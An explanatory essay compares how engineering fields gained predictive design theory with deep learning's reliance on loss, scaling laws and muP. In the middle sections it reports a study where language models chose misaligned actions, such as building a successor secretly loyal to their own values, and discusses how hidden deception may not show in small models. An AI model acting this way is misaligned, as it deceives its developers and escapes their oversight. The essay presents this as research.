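# How engineering fields moved from rules of thumb to predictive design theory, and what this implies for deep learning

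## What separates a rule of thumb from a design theory

A design theory lets an engineer calculate, before building anything, whether a design will perform as required. Three fields began without a design theory and now have one. Structural engineering is the design of bridges, buildings and other things that must carry weight. Thermodynamics is the science of heat and work. It developed around the heat engine, a machine that takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into motion and gives off the rest to something cold. Materials science is the study of how the make-up and processing of metals, ceramics and plastics affect their properties.

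Deep learning, the method behind current AI models, has produced many working products but little design theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that a theory is on its way, but concedes that practitioners found today's training methods largely by trial and error. People use the word "theory" for several different things, and how far along the field is depends on which one they mean. The example of a floor beam shows how they differ.

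### Will this beam hold?

*Rules of Thumb for Steel Design*, by Ruddy and Ioannides, gives the example of a steel beam that spans 30 feet (9.1 metres) and carries a strip of floor 10 feet wide. The floor and everything on it weigh 140 pounds per square foot. Engineers call whatever a structure must withstand its load. Here the load is this weight, but it can also be wind, snow or an earthquake.

The quickest way to size the beam is to use a rule of thumb, an instruction that has worked before but comes with no explanation or stated limits. Ruddy and Ioannides multiply the length of a floor beam in feet by 0.6 to get its depth in inches, which gives 18 inches. *Structural Steel Design Tips*, a sheet for architecture students from the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), allows half an inch of depth per foot of length, which gives 15 inches, and advises going up a size if the load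 is heavy. The two rules differ by three inches on the same beam, and neither formula includes the weight of the floor. AISC says a licensed professional should check the result by structural analysis, and SAISC, the Southern African steel institute, says of its own shortcuts that there is "no guarantee that they are correct".

An empirical law is a formula fitted to measurements. Suppose a workshop breaks a few hundred wooden beams of different widths, depths and lengths. The breaking loads will lie close to k × width × depth² ÷ length, where k is a number that the workshop fits separately for each kind of wood. It can now answer for a beam nobody has broken, provided the dimensions and the wood fall within the range of the tests. It has no idea why depth should count twice, and so no way of knowing whether the formula carries over to a steel beam with an I-shaped cross-section. (It does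 not.)

An explanatory theory shows why a rule works. A loaded beam sags, which squeezes its upper part and stretches its lower part. This produces stress, which the textbook chapter *Static Equilibrium and Elasticity* defines as force per unit area. Bending stress is highest at the top and bottom faces and falls to zero in between. In a rectangular wooden beam, doubling the depth doubles both the material that resists bending and its leverage about the middle, so the beam can carry four times as much. The I-shape puts most of a beam's steel near the top and bottom faces because the bending stress is highest there.

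Explanation also exposes the hidden conditions of a rule of thumb. On the engineers' forum Eng-Tips, a user called bisandcan described an older colleague who would never use a beam shallower than half an inch per foot, and another engineer answered by tracing the rule to bending theory. For a beam that rests freely on its two ends under an evenly spread load, the theory gives

sag ÷ span = (5/24) × (f ÷ E) × (span ÷ depth)

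where f is the highest stress in the beam and E is the stiffness of the material. If the sag may not exceed 1/240 of the span, then depth ÷ span must be at least 50 f ÷ E. Put in a stress of 24,000 pounds per square inch (psi) and steel's stiffness of about 29 million psi, and the answer is 0.0414, or roughly 1/24, which is half an inch per foot. The rule turns out to be about sagging rather than breaking, and it assumes that particular stress. A stronger steel worked to 33,000 psi is no stiffer, so it would need about 0.68 inches per foot, and the colleague's rule would leave a 30-foot beam more than five inches too shallow.

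A theory can explain a good deal and still give bad design advice. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) recalls testing wings in a supersonic wind tunnel between 1946 and 1948. A new theory by Allen Puckett, which treated air as frictionless, predicted that a triangular wing would have much less drag if its thickest line lay well forward. Vincenti's group built one wing with that line 20% of the way back and another with it 50% of the way back, and the first had more drag. Puckett's calculated pressures seem to have been about right, but those pressures made the air turbulent over about three quarters of the first wing, compared with a quarter of the second, and turbulent air causes more friction. Vincenti argues that judging a theory as a tool for design differs from judging it as an account of nature.

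A design calculation tests whether one particular object can carry its load. The floor puts 1,400 pounds on each foot of the 30-foot beam. The bending moment, the turning effect of the load at mid-span, equals load per foot × length² ÷ 8, or 157,500 foot-pounds. Ruddy and Ioannides pick a standard section 18 inches deep that weighs 50 pounds per foot and can take 176,000 foot-pounds before the stress reaches the permitted 24,000 psi. The actual load produces a stress of about 21,500 psi, so the beam passes, and its stress is well below the 36,000 psi at which this steel starts to deform permanently. A section of the same depth and steel that weighs 35 pounds per foot satisfies the rule of thumb equally well, but it fails the check because it reaches the permitted stress at about 115,000 foot-pounds.

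Materials behave differently beyond 36,000 psi. Structural steel is ductile, meaning it stretches a good deal before it breaks, so an overloaded beam usually bends visibly first. Glass and cast iron are brittle and break with almost no stretching.

### From a calculation to a guarantee

The calculation assumes steel of exactly that strength and a floor of exactly that weight. Real steel varies from batch to batch, and people overfill rooms. A design-grade guarantee has to cover this variation. It says that a design will not fail in a named way under named conditions, with a stated margin or probability. The Eurocodes, Europe's common standards for structures, express this guarantee as a reliability index, with a target of 3.8 over 50 years. The index is roughly the number of standard deviations between the expected safety margin and failure. If the margin follows a normal distribution, 3.8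 corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000.

*Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) calculates how close designs that follow the code come to this target. Across 810 weighted design cases, the average index was 3.74, 3.51 or 3.48, depending on which of three permitted formulas for combining loads a country adopts. Under the formula with the highest average, individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or, on the same normal assumption, from 8 failures in 1,000 to 3 in a million. Köhler and colleagues warn that all these values depend on their assumptions, and add that some 20 years of use have brought no reports of higher failure rates. The guarantee for a building also depends on conditions listed in the European Commission's *Major Concepts of the EN Eurocodes*: an assumed working life, the maintenance that the designers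 anticipated, and quality control in design, construction and use.

A field can have some of these kinds of answer without the others. Before the Renaissance, builders had rules but no calculation, and according to *The theory of structures* (Heyman, 1996), their rules of proportion were effectively correct. They also had a large margin of safety, since the stone in a medieval cathedral bears a tenth to a hundredth of the stress that would crush it. An empirical law needs measurements but no explanation. Even a design calculation can use a fitted formula, as long as the design stays inside the range of the fit. The guarantee is harder to get on its own. Testing alone could support it in principle, but to show with 95% confidence that a type of beam fails less than 7 times in 100,000 over 50 years, an engineer would have to watch about 43,000 beams for 50 years without a failure. Engineers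 instead measure how strengths and loads vary and calculate the failure rate from that, so for rare failures a guarantee depends on a theory that they trust beyond the cases they have tested.

### Neural networks and their loss

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer sets by learning from examples, called training data. The formula is arranged in layers of simple units called neurons. Most of the parameters are weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the strengths of the connections between neurons. A language model's training data is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

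In training, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, which is 0.69 if the probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The loss is the average of these errors. An algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to more text. Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate it as 6 × parameters × tokens, so a network with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text needs about 2 × 10²² operations. Developers usually follow this pretraining with post-training, a shorter stage on example conversations and preferences that turns the network into an assistant.

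Simon and colleagues stress that the training process is easy to observe. A researcher can record every parameter at every step, which no metallurgist can do for the atoms in a girder. They see complexity as the obstacle to theory, because the architecture, data, training objective and learning rule are all known but their interaction is very hard to analyse.

### Why a low loss leaves behaviour open

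Behaviour is what a model does in use, such as completing a task, refusing a request or deceiving someone. Loss averages error over a large amount of mostly ordinary text, so rare events barely change it. If two models differ only by 5 units of error on each of 100 tokens in a million, their losses differ by 0.0005, even if those 100 tokens are where one model agrees to help a poisoner.

Performance on common tasks can also diverge from the trend in average loss. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), average loss falls smoothly as models grow, while performance on individual tasks improves, levels off or gets worse. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that a linear law for predicting task performance from loss fitted closely in only 39% of cases.

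Loss is still a decent guide to what a model can do when the pretraining data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that, under this condition, models with equal loss have equal capabilities across sizes and architectures. It may still be impossible to predict what those capabilities will be. However, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger models beat smaller ones at equal loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model pretrained with different values of a single setting. After further training, the versions with losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064 did noticeably better on reasoning tasks than the version with 2.6088. This result may be compatible with Mayilvahanan's because the comparison comes after further training, but it means the lowest loss need not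 give the best finished model.

Training data strongly affect what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. For one model, synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations made up about 1% of the text. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as building a successor AI that follows its developers' specification or one secretly loyal to the model's own values. The model without the added documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with them did so 9% of the time. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for good conduct, the rates were 34% and 9%, while the average scores on seven capability tests were 49%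 and 45%.

Tice and colleagues used small models that answered two-option questions, with one training run per condition, and compared the finished models on capability tests rather than on loss. Many of the extra documents also covered the same scenarios as the test questions. But the effect held on questions with no matching documents, where the share of misaligned answers before post-training fell from 40% to 6%. That drop is hard to explain as a by-product of competence. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that some leading commercial models with nearly identical reasoning scores react in opposite ways when a user starts from a false premise.

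For a trained model, "Will it hold?" therefore becomes several questions. One can ask about its loss, its ability at some task, or a behaviour such as deception, and its load is the range of inputs and situations it will meet. Loss can be predicted with neural scaling laws, which are empirical laws fitted to many training runs. Simon and colleagues propose the name learning mechanics for the theory they see emerging behind such regularities. They say it favours average-case predictions, about what typically happens, over worst-case bounds on what cannot happen under stated assumptions. Predictions of behaviour are weaker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tests before release do not reliably predict risk in real use, and current techniques do not bring failure rates down to the level that many high-stakes uses require. The remaining question is which kind of answer anyone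 can now give for each property of a trained model: a rule of thumb, an empirical law, an explanatory theory, a design calculation or a design-grade guarantee.

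## How size changes a design: rules of proportion, scale models and small training runs

A small version of a design is cheap to build and test, but the results are useful for a large version only if the designer knows how they change with size. Medieval masons copied the same proportions at every scale. Naval engineers in the 1870s worked out which measurements carry over from a model to a ship, and AI developers now use a similar idea to choose training settings for large networks.

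### Rules of proportion in masonry

Masons sized the parts of a building as fractions of its span, the distance between its supports. *Galileo was Wrong* (Huerta, 2006) cites a late Gothic manual that sets the wall's thickness at a tenth of the choir's span and the depth of the buttresses, which prop up the wall from outside, at three tenths. Other Gothic rules set the depth of the buttresses at about a quarter of the span, and Renaissance rules set it between a third and a half. Masons considered these fractions correct for a building of any size.

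Jacques Heyman, the engineer who judged such rules effectively correct, made three assumptions about masonry: the stone never crushes, the joints cannot resist being pulled apart, and the stones do not slide. An arch can then collapse only by hinging open at several joints. Each stone passes its load to the next along a path called the line of thrust, which has the shape of a hanging chain turned upside down, as Robert Hooke observed in 1675. The arch stands if at least one such line fits inside the stonework, a result known as the safe theorem. A semicircular arch needs a thickness of about 1/18 of its span to contain one.

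Doubling every dimension of an arch makes each stone eight times as heavy. But all the stones gain weight in the same proportion, so the line of thrust stays in the same place relative to the arch. A 30-metre arch is therefore as stable as a 10-metre arch of the same shape. Huerta points out that the 14-metre dome of San Biagio in Montepulciano has much the same proportions as the 42-metre dome of St Peter's in Rome.

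### Galileo's square-cube argument

Galileo attacked this way of designing in his 1638 dialogue *Two New Sciences*. In the opening pages, which Fowler reproduces in *Galileo on Scaling*, the characters discuss a remark by an old workman at the Venetian shipyard. He had told them that a big ship needs heavier scaffolding and bracing at its launch than a small one, because the big ship might break under its own weight. One character cannot see why, since a large circle has the same properties as a small one. Galileo answers that a large machine is weaker for its size than a small one with the same proportions and material.

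A column 10 metres tall and 1 metre square, made of sandstone weighing 20 kilonewtons (about two tonnes) per cubic metre, weighs 200 kilonewtons. The stress at its base is therefore 0.2 newtons per square millimetre (N/mm²). Doubling every dimension multiplies the weight by eight, to 1,600 kilonewtons, but the cross-section by only four, so the stress doubles to 0.4 N/mm². If the stone crushes at 20 N/mm², a column of these proportions will crush under its own weight at a height of 1,000 metres.

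Beams follow the same pattern. Galileo proved in *Two New Sciences* (University of Virginia online translation) that a cylinder's resistance to bending grows with the cube of its diameter. If the cylinder keeps its shape as it grows, its weight also grows with the cube of its size, but that weight acts on a longer lever, so the bending effect grows with the fourth power. A beam twice as large in every direction is 8 times as strong but has to withstand 16 times the bending from its own weight. Galileo concluded that a wooden rod sticking out of a wall, with a length 100 times its breadth, can only just hold itself up at one particular size, and any larger rod of that shape breaks.

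A designer can know how a quantity changes with size without being able to calculate the quantity itself. Galileo's account of bending, as Huerta explains, left out the compression on one side of the beam, and Parent gave the first correct analysis in 1713. The mistake changed the calculated strength of every beam by the same factor, so it did not affect the comparison between large and small beams.

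### When a rule survives enlargement

Galileo extended the argument to palaces and temples, which seems to imply that the masons' rules were wrong. Huerta replies that the great buildings designed by those rules are still standing, but this is weak evidence by itself because we can't count the buildings that fell. A more convincing defense of the rules is that stress, although it grows with size as Galileo said, hardly ever determines whether a masonry building stands.

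Huerta works through the example of a semicircular sandstone arch that spans 18 metres. The arch must be about 1 metre thick to contain a line of thrust. An engineer who considered only strength, and allowed a stress of 4 N/mm² (a fifth of what would crush the stone), would add just 80 millimetres to that. The stresses would be low, but the arch would be on the verge of folding up. The usual allowance for stability doubles the minimum thickness to about 2 metres, which makes the arch safe. This allowance does not depend on the strength of the stone.

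A rule of proportion works for a larger structure only if nothing it leaves out grows with size. The masons' rules don't strictly meet this condition, because they leave out stress, which grows with size. They worked anyway because the stress started so low that no builder enlarged a design enough for it to matter. In the nine large buildings that Huerta lists, including St Peter's and Hagia Sophia, the average stress in the most heavily loaded parts is between 0.6 and 4.4 N/mm². In six stone bridges with spans of 70 to 96 metres, it is between 4.4 and 7.0 N/mm².

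The rules therefore worked only within a range of sizes, which the masons had no way to calculate. Huerta puts the limit for the sandstone arch at a span of about 128 metres if the stress must stay below 4 N/mm², and at 640 metres if the stone may reach its crushing strength. The longest stone arch Huerta mentions, built in China in 1972, spans 120 metres. Other kinds of structure can be enlarged much less before they become unsafe, and several bridges failed after engineers enlarged a type that had worked well at smaller sizes.

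### Froude's ship models

Shipbuilders also had rules about shape. *Clippers, yachts, and the false promise of the wave line* (Ferreiro and Pollara, 2017) describes one that John Scott Russell announced in 1843 after testing more than 100 hulls. Russell held that the bow should follow a sine curve whose length depended on the ship's speed. The rule influenced some very fast sailing ships, but the shipbuilder James Napier lost money on each of several steamers that followed it. The rule also gave no way to calculate the power a ship would need, because Russell assumed that a hull of the right shape would meet no resistance from waves.

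William Froude, an English engineer who knew Russell, compared this shape with a blunter one drawn by eye from water birds. The Science Museum Group's *One of four original Swan and Raven models* records that Froude made models of both shapes in lengths of 3, 6 and 12 feet and towed them from a steam launch on the River Dart in 1867. At higher speeds the blunt models met less resistance. The three sizes also let Froude work out how resistance changes with scale, which many earlier experimenters had failed to do. The British Association for the Advancement of Science still advised against using small models to predict the performance of ships. Froude disagreed, and in 1871 he began operating a towing tank near Torquay that the Royal Navy had paid for.

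The key was to separate the resistance caused by making waves from the friction of water against the hull. The two change with size in different ways, so scaling up a model's total resistance gives the wrong figure for the ship.

Waves are the easier part to scale. A wave that keeps pace with a ship has a length proportional to the square of the ship's speed. If a model is 1/25 as long as the ship and moves at 1/5 of the ship's speed, its waves are also 1/25 as long and lie along the hull in the same pattern. Engineers call these corresponding speeds, and find them by keeping speed ÷ √length the same for ship and model. At these speeds, the water pressure on the ship is 25 times as high as on the model, because pressure grows with the square of speed. The pressure acts on 625 times the area, so the force is 25 × 625 = 15,625 times as large, which is the cube of 25.

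Scientific American's *Simple Explanation of Model Basin Methods*, published in 1907, works through the method for a 500-foot ship and a 20-foot model:

1. Tow the model at a range of speeds and record the pull.
2. Calculate the friction on the model from tests on flat surfaces, and subtract it. At 4 knots this leaves 7.73 pounds, nearly all of it from waves. (The remainder comes from eddies, which are small in a well-designed ship.)
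3. Multiply the speed by √25, so that 4 knots for the model corresponds to 20 knots for the ship.
4. Multiply the 7.73 pounds by 25³, which gives about 120,800 pounds, and then by 1.026 because salt water is denser than fresh. The result is about 123,900 pounds.
5. Calculate the friction on the full-sized hull separately, and add it.

Pulling with 123,900 pounds at 20 knots takes about 7,600 horsepower, not counting friction. A designer can therefore work out the engine size needed before anyone builds the ship. No one at the time, including Froude, could calculate a hull's wave resistance from its shape, so the method is to measure that resistance on a model and use theory only for the change of size.

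Froude checked the method by towing a full-size naval ship, HMS Greyhound, and measuring its resistance. According to Scientific American, the result agreed very closely with the estimate from a small model. One ship is not much evidence for a general law, but Ferreiro and Pollara report that more than a century of theory and experiment has since supported it. By 1907 six countries had government towing tanks.

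Friction remained the weak point. Froude's *Report to the Lords Commissioners of the Admiralty on Experiments*, printed in 1874, describes separate tests of how friction varies with speed and other conditions. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1907) gives the resulting formula as f × S × Vⁿ, where S is the wetted area, V is the speed, and f and n come from experiments. For surfaces as long as a ship, n is about 1.83. If n and f were the same for the model, friction on the ship in the example would be about 11,900 times the friction on the model, well short of 15,625. But f falls as the surface gets longer, which widens the gap. Scientific American warned that the values in use came from towing fairly small, smooth surfaces slowly, whereas real hulls are longer, rougher and faster.

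The US Navy used 20-foot models, while European tanks commonly used 12-foot ones. The U.S. Naval Institute article explains that the forces on a larger model are easier to measure accurately and that the results need less extrapolation to full size. Engineers preferred to extrapolate less even when they had a good scaling law.

### Dimensionless numbers

Speed ÷ √length has different values in knots and feet than in metres and seconds. Engineers now use the Froude number, speed ÷ √(g × length), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its units cancel out, so it is dimensionless. It is 0.27 for both the 500-foot ship at 20 knots and its 20-foot model at 4 knots. According to San Diego State University's *History of the Froude Number*, Froude's ratio had units, and he acknowledged that Ferdinand Reech had found the law of corresponding speeds about twenty years earlier.

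Engineers call two systems similar if they have the same shape and the same values of every dimensionless number that affects the result. Two such numbers are the thickness of an arch divided by its span, and the height of a stone column divided by the height at which it would crush under its own weight. The second is 0.01 for the 10-metre sandstone column. The masons kept the first number fixed and could ignore the second because it was tiny.

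A scale model often can't match all the relevant numbers at once, so a test can be exactly right about one effect and badly wrong about another. Friction depends on the Reynolds number, which is speed × length ÷ kinematic viscosity (viscosity divided by density). To match it in the same water, a model 1/25 the length of a ship would have to travel 25 times as fast as the ship, or 500 knots in the example. To match the Froude number, it has to travel at 4 knots. Because the model can't do both, Froude had to calculate friction separately.

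### Tuning a small network for a large one

Developers of neural networks face a similar problem with hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training starts. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The network learns slowly if the rate is too low, while too high a rate makes training unstable and the loss rises sharply. Finding the best value takes many training runs, which is affordable for a small network but far too expensive for the largest ones.

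The best learning rate for a small network is normally wrong for a wider one, which has more neurons in each layer. A neuron in the middle of a network multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are random at first, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum grows only with √n. Standard parametrisation, the ordinary way of setting up a network, makes the initial weights smaller in wider networks so that the neurons' outputs are about the same size at any width when training begins.

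Once training starts, the cancellation no longer holds. Each step moves the n weights in directions that reinforce one another, so their combined effect grows with n. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the width. At the same learning rate, one step therefore changes a neuron's output about 16 times as much in a network 16 times as wide.

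Dividing the learning rate by 16 everywhere fixes those neurons but makes the embedding layer learn too slowly. This layer is the table where a language model first looks up a list of numbers for each token. A lookup does not sum across the width of the network, so the embedding layer did not need a lower rate. No single learning rate suits both kinds of layer as the width changes.

Maximal update parametrisation, or muP, gives each kind of layer its own scaling rule. For networks trained with Adam, it divides the learning rate of the middle layers by the width and leaves the embedding layer's unchanged. It also changes the starting weights of the last layer and the scaling of attention, the step in which a language model relates tokens to one another. The aim is to keep the signals inside the network, and the changes that training makes to them, the same size at every width. *Learning Rate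 Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) expresses this as the ratio of update size to weight size, which muP holds roughly constant. This ratio is dimensionless, and Simon and colleagues group muP with the use of dimensionless numbers in physics.

*Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) traces maximal update parametrization (muP) to a 2021 paper by Yang and Hu, who were studying what networks learn as their width approaches infinity. In 2022 Yang and colleagues turned it into a practical method called muTransfer. A developer sets up a small network according to muP, searches for the best settings, and then uses them to train the large network without searching again. This works if training follows nearly the same course at every width.

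### Where the transfer holds and where it breaks

For some years the evidence that muP works was mainly experimental. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that, under muP, the best learning rate settles at a fixed, nonzero value as a network gets wider. Under standard parametrisation, the best learning rate keeps shifting with width. The proof covers linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Networks used in practice also apply a nonlinear function to each neuron's output, so the proof does not cover any language model in use.

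*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) points out that practice violates several assumptions behind muP. The derivation takes the width to infinity while the number of training steps stays finite, but real training runs have many steps compared with their width. It also assumes a fixed amount of data, whereas developers usually train larger models on more. Finally, it assumes that the updates line up fully with the signals they act on, but in practice this alignment is always imperfect.

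To find out why muP works anyway, Kalra and Barkeshli identified four differences between it and standard parametrisation and tested all 16 combinations. Nearly all the benefit came from muP's higher learning rate for the embedding layer. When they made that one change to standard parametrisation, the learning rate transferred about as well as under muP. When they removed it from muP, training became unstable again. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without using the rest of the theory, at least for the GPT-style models in these experiments.

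They also measured how much a slightly wrong learning rate hurts performance. Under muP, errors in extrapolating the learning rate from narrow networks mattered less as the width grew. This is reassuring, since any search on small networks will miss the best value by a little. Weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training, made the loss easier to predict across widths, but it made errors in the learning rate more harmful when the amount of data grew along with the model.

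Weight decay also matters for long training runs. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which muTransfer worked mainly in the early stages of training, and developers had to adjust weight decay to extend the effect. A short test run can therefore make muTransfer look more effective than it would be in a full run, because the longer the full run is, the more of it the test leaves out.

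Transfer can also fail suddenly. In one experiment in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), the best learning rate under muP moved steadily towards about 0.1 as the network widened, then jumped abruptly at a width of 8,192. Tests on narrower networks alone would have given no warning. The paper suggests that the network can lower its loss in more than one way, that different ways dominate at different widths, and that each needs its own learning rate. Dividing the second layer's learning rate by 50 largely removed the problem and also lowered the loss. If that explanation is right, the fix resembles Froude's method of separating two effects that scale differently. But Froude knew beforehand that friction and waves were separate effects, whereas the researchers split the learning rates after seeing the jump.

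Width is also only one kind of size. Researchers have had to work out further rules for depth (the number of layers), other architectures and other training algorithms. Many developers instead fit a formula to the best learning rates they have found at several sizes. Kalra and Barkeshli note that such formulas may not hold beyond the range of sizes used to fit them, and that fitting them requires searches that use a lot of compute.

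### Why behaviour does not carry over

A ship model and a small training run give different kinds of information. Engineers take a measurement from the ship model and use Froude's law to convert it into the resistance of the full-sized ship. A small training run with muP gives the developer a setting to use on the large network. muP alone does not predict how well that network will perform, so developers use neural scaling laws to estimate its loss.

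We can learn even less from muP about how a model will behave. Its rules keep signals and updates at a steady size, and they depend on the architecture and training algorithm, so they would be the same for a network trained on medical textbooks and one trained on forged letters. Tice and colleagues compared models that behaved very differently because of their training text alone, and muP would have scaled the learning rate identically for all of them.

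Developers can test a small model's behaviour directly and hope that a larger one will behave the same way. If a small model never deceives anyone in a set of tests, it may have no inclination to deceive, or it may be too weak to plan a deception and keep its story consistent. The tests don't account for the second possibility, and the ability to deceive tends to grow with size. To scale up the result as Froude scaled up resistance, a developer would have to know what to hold constant between the small model and the large one. Researchers don't yet know what that is for deception.

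## Laws fitted to records: Cornish steam engines and neural scaling laws

Froude could scale up a model's wave resistance because he knew what to hold constant between the model and the ship. Engineers who lack such a rule can still measure many full-sized machines and look for a pattern. Mine engineers in Cornwall did this with steam engines in the first half of the nineteenth century. They more than doubled the work they got from each bushel of coal, even though the accepted theory of heat was wrong. AI developers now predict the loss of a large network from records of smaller training runs.

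### What a bushel of coal could lift

Steam engines pumped floodwater out of Cornish tin and copper mines. Their coal came by sea from Wales and was expensive, so mine owners compared engines by their duty, the number of pounds of water an engine raised by one foot per bushel of coal. An engine that lifted 100,000 pounds of water by 200 feet on one bushel had a duty of 20 million.

Duty converts roughly into efficiency. Good coal releases about 14,000 British thermal units of heat per pound, enough to lift 10.9 million pounds by one foot. Molesworth's *Pocketbook of Useful Formulæ and Memoranda for Civil and Mechanical Engineers* gives the weight of a bushel of Welsh coal as 94 pounds, so an engine that turned all of the coal's heat into work would have a duty of about 1,000 million. (No engine can do this, as Carnot's theory later explained.) A duty of 20 million therefore means an efficiency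 of about 2%.

The English engineer John Smeaton began with a survey. Pole (1844), in *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, reports that fifteen engines at Newcastle had an average duty of 5.59 million in 1769. Smeaton then varied each part of a small model engine in turn until he found the best combination, as Nuvolari and Verbong (2001) describe in *The Development of Steam Power Technology*. Pole found no new invention in the resulting engines, whose duty Smeaton had raised by nearly half just by improving their proportions. James Watt did add an invention, a separate vessel for condensing the steam, which let the main cylinder stay hot.

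| Engine | Duty (millions) | Approximate efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Average of fifteen Newcastle engines, 1769 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Smeaton's engine at Long Benton, 1772 | 9.45 | 1.0% |
| Watt's mature design, late 1700s | 26 | 2.8% |
| Average reported Cornish engine, 1812 | 19.3 | 1.9% |
| Average reported Cornish engine, 1838 | 48.7 | 4.8% |
| Average reported Cornish engine, early 1840s | over 50 | about 5% |
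| Best Cornish engines, early 1840s | over 100 | about 10% |

The first three rows are based on an assumed bushel of 84 pounds, the usual weight for Newcastle coal. The 1812 average is lower than Watt's figure partly because mine owners neglected their engines after his patent expired in 1800.

### Lean's Engine Reporter

In 1811 a group of mine managers agreed to publish the performance of their engines every month, and appointed a respected colleague, Joel Lean, to collect the figures. *Lean's Engine Reporter* listed each engine's dimensions, load, strokes, coal consumption and duty, and named the engineer in charge. Lean's family continued it for most of the century.

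The duty came from a simple formula:

duty = weight of water per stroke × length of stroke × number of strokes ÷ bushels of coal

A locked counter on the engine recorded the strokes, and only the reporter had the key. The other quantities were less reliable. The Leans calculated the weight of water from the size of the pumps, so a pump that leaked or failed to fill made the duty look too high. *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, Nuvolari's longer study of these records, cites tests on three engines in which this error was about 4%, 7.6% and 13.5%. An engineer could also cheat by shortening the stroke. Mines chose which engines to enter, and in 1834 the *Reporter* covered only about half of the pumping engines that Thomas Lean, Joel's son, counted in Cornwall. Large engines were overrepresented. These flaws matter when comparing two similar engines, but they can't explain a rise in average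 duty from 19 million to nearly 49 million.

Much of the gain came from using steam at high pressure and shutting off the supply early in each stroke, so that the steam already in the cylinder expanded to finish the stroke. Richard Trevithick built an engine of this type in 1812, and others added insulation, better valves and stronger pump parts. The historian Donald Cardwell estimated, using the later theory of heat engines, that higher pressure could account for an improvement of about 40% over Watt's engines. But one Cornish engine reached a duty of 125 million in an 1835 trial, more than four times that of Watt's best engine. Most of the difference probably came from small changes that nobody could have ranked without measurements.

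Vincenti, who compared the supersonic wings, argues that engineers often use systematic data in place of a missing scientific theory. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, applies this to Cornwall. An engineer planning a new engine could not calculate its duty, but could see which existing designs did best and make a modest change to one of them. The following months' figures showed whether the change had worked. Publicity alone also seems to have helped. An old Boulton and Watt engine at the Stray Park mine doubled its duty, from 16 million to 32 million, within about three years of entering the reports.

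Engineers elsewhere tended to patent their improvements. Nuvolari finds that Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.38% in 1698–1812 to 0.89% in 1813–1852, when its engines improved most. These percentages exaggerate the change in Cornish patenting, since the counts are 12 out of 128 and 9 out of 1,007. The share fell mainly because patenting boomed in the rest of Britain. Individual cases support Nuvolari's reading better. Samuel Grose declined to patent his insulation although a friend advised him to, and when James Sims patented a two-cylinder engine in 1841, other mines avoided it despite its excellent duty.

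Sharing suited both investors and engineers. Investors usually owned stakes in several mines, so they gained when the whole district improved. Engineers worked from one commission to the next and wanted a public record of their successes. The historian Bridget Howard suggests that the *Reporter* began as a way to promote the engines of Arthur Woolf, a prominent engineer. Nuvolari replies that the figures reported from a public trial in the 1820s gave Woolf's two-cylinder design no advantage, after which most mines chose the cheaper single-cylinder engine.

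### Palmer's impossible engines

Many engineers outside Cornwall did not believe the figures. In 1838 G. H. Palmer told the Institution of Civil Engineers in London that they broke the laws of nature. Using the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid that could be neither made nor destroyed, he calculated that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. He did not doubt the Cornishmen's sincerity, but thought they were "surpassing the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform". That year the 61 engines in the *Reporter* averaged 48.7 million, above Palmer's limit.

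Palmer was right to ask for strong evidence, since the *Reporter* did overstate duty somewhat. But he had reason to trust it more than he did, because independent observers had repeatedly checked the best engines in special trials, and the mine owner John Taylor could see the savings in his coal bills. Palmer's theory had never been tested on high-pressure engines, so it was a poor reason to reject careful measurements of them.

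Thomas Wicksteed, the engineer of a London waterworks, went to Cornwall to study the engines. In 1838 the company bought one on condition that it sustain a duty of 90 million for twelve months, with a penalty if it failed.

### A formula for loss

The *Reporter* was mainly a table, from which engineers drew their own conclusions. A neural scaling law goes a step further and fits a formula to the table. The best-known version predicts the loss L of a language model from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D in its training text:

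L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Researchers choose the five constants E, A, B, a and b to match the losses of many finished training runs.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having a limited amount of text. The exponents a and b determine how fast these extra losses shrink as parameters and text are added. If a is 0.34, doubling the number of parameters cuts the extra loss from limited parameters by about 21%, and cutting it in half takes nearly eight times as many parameters.

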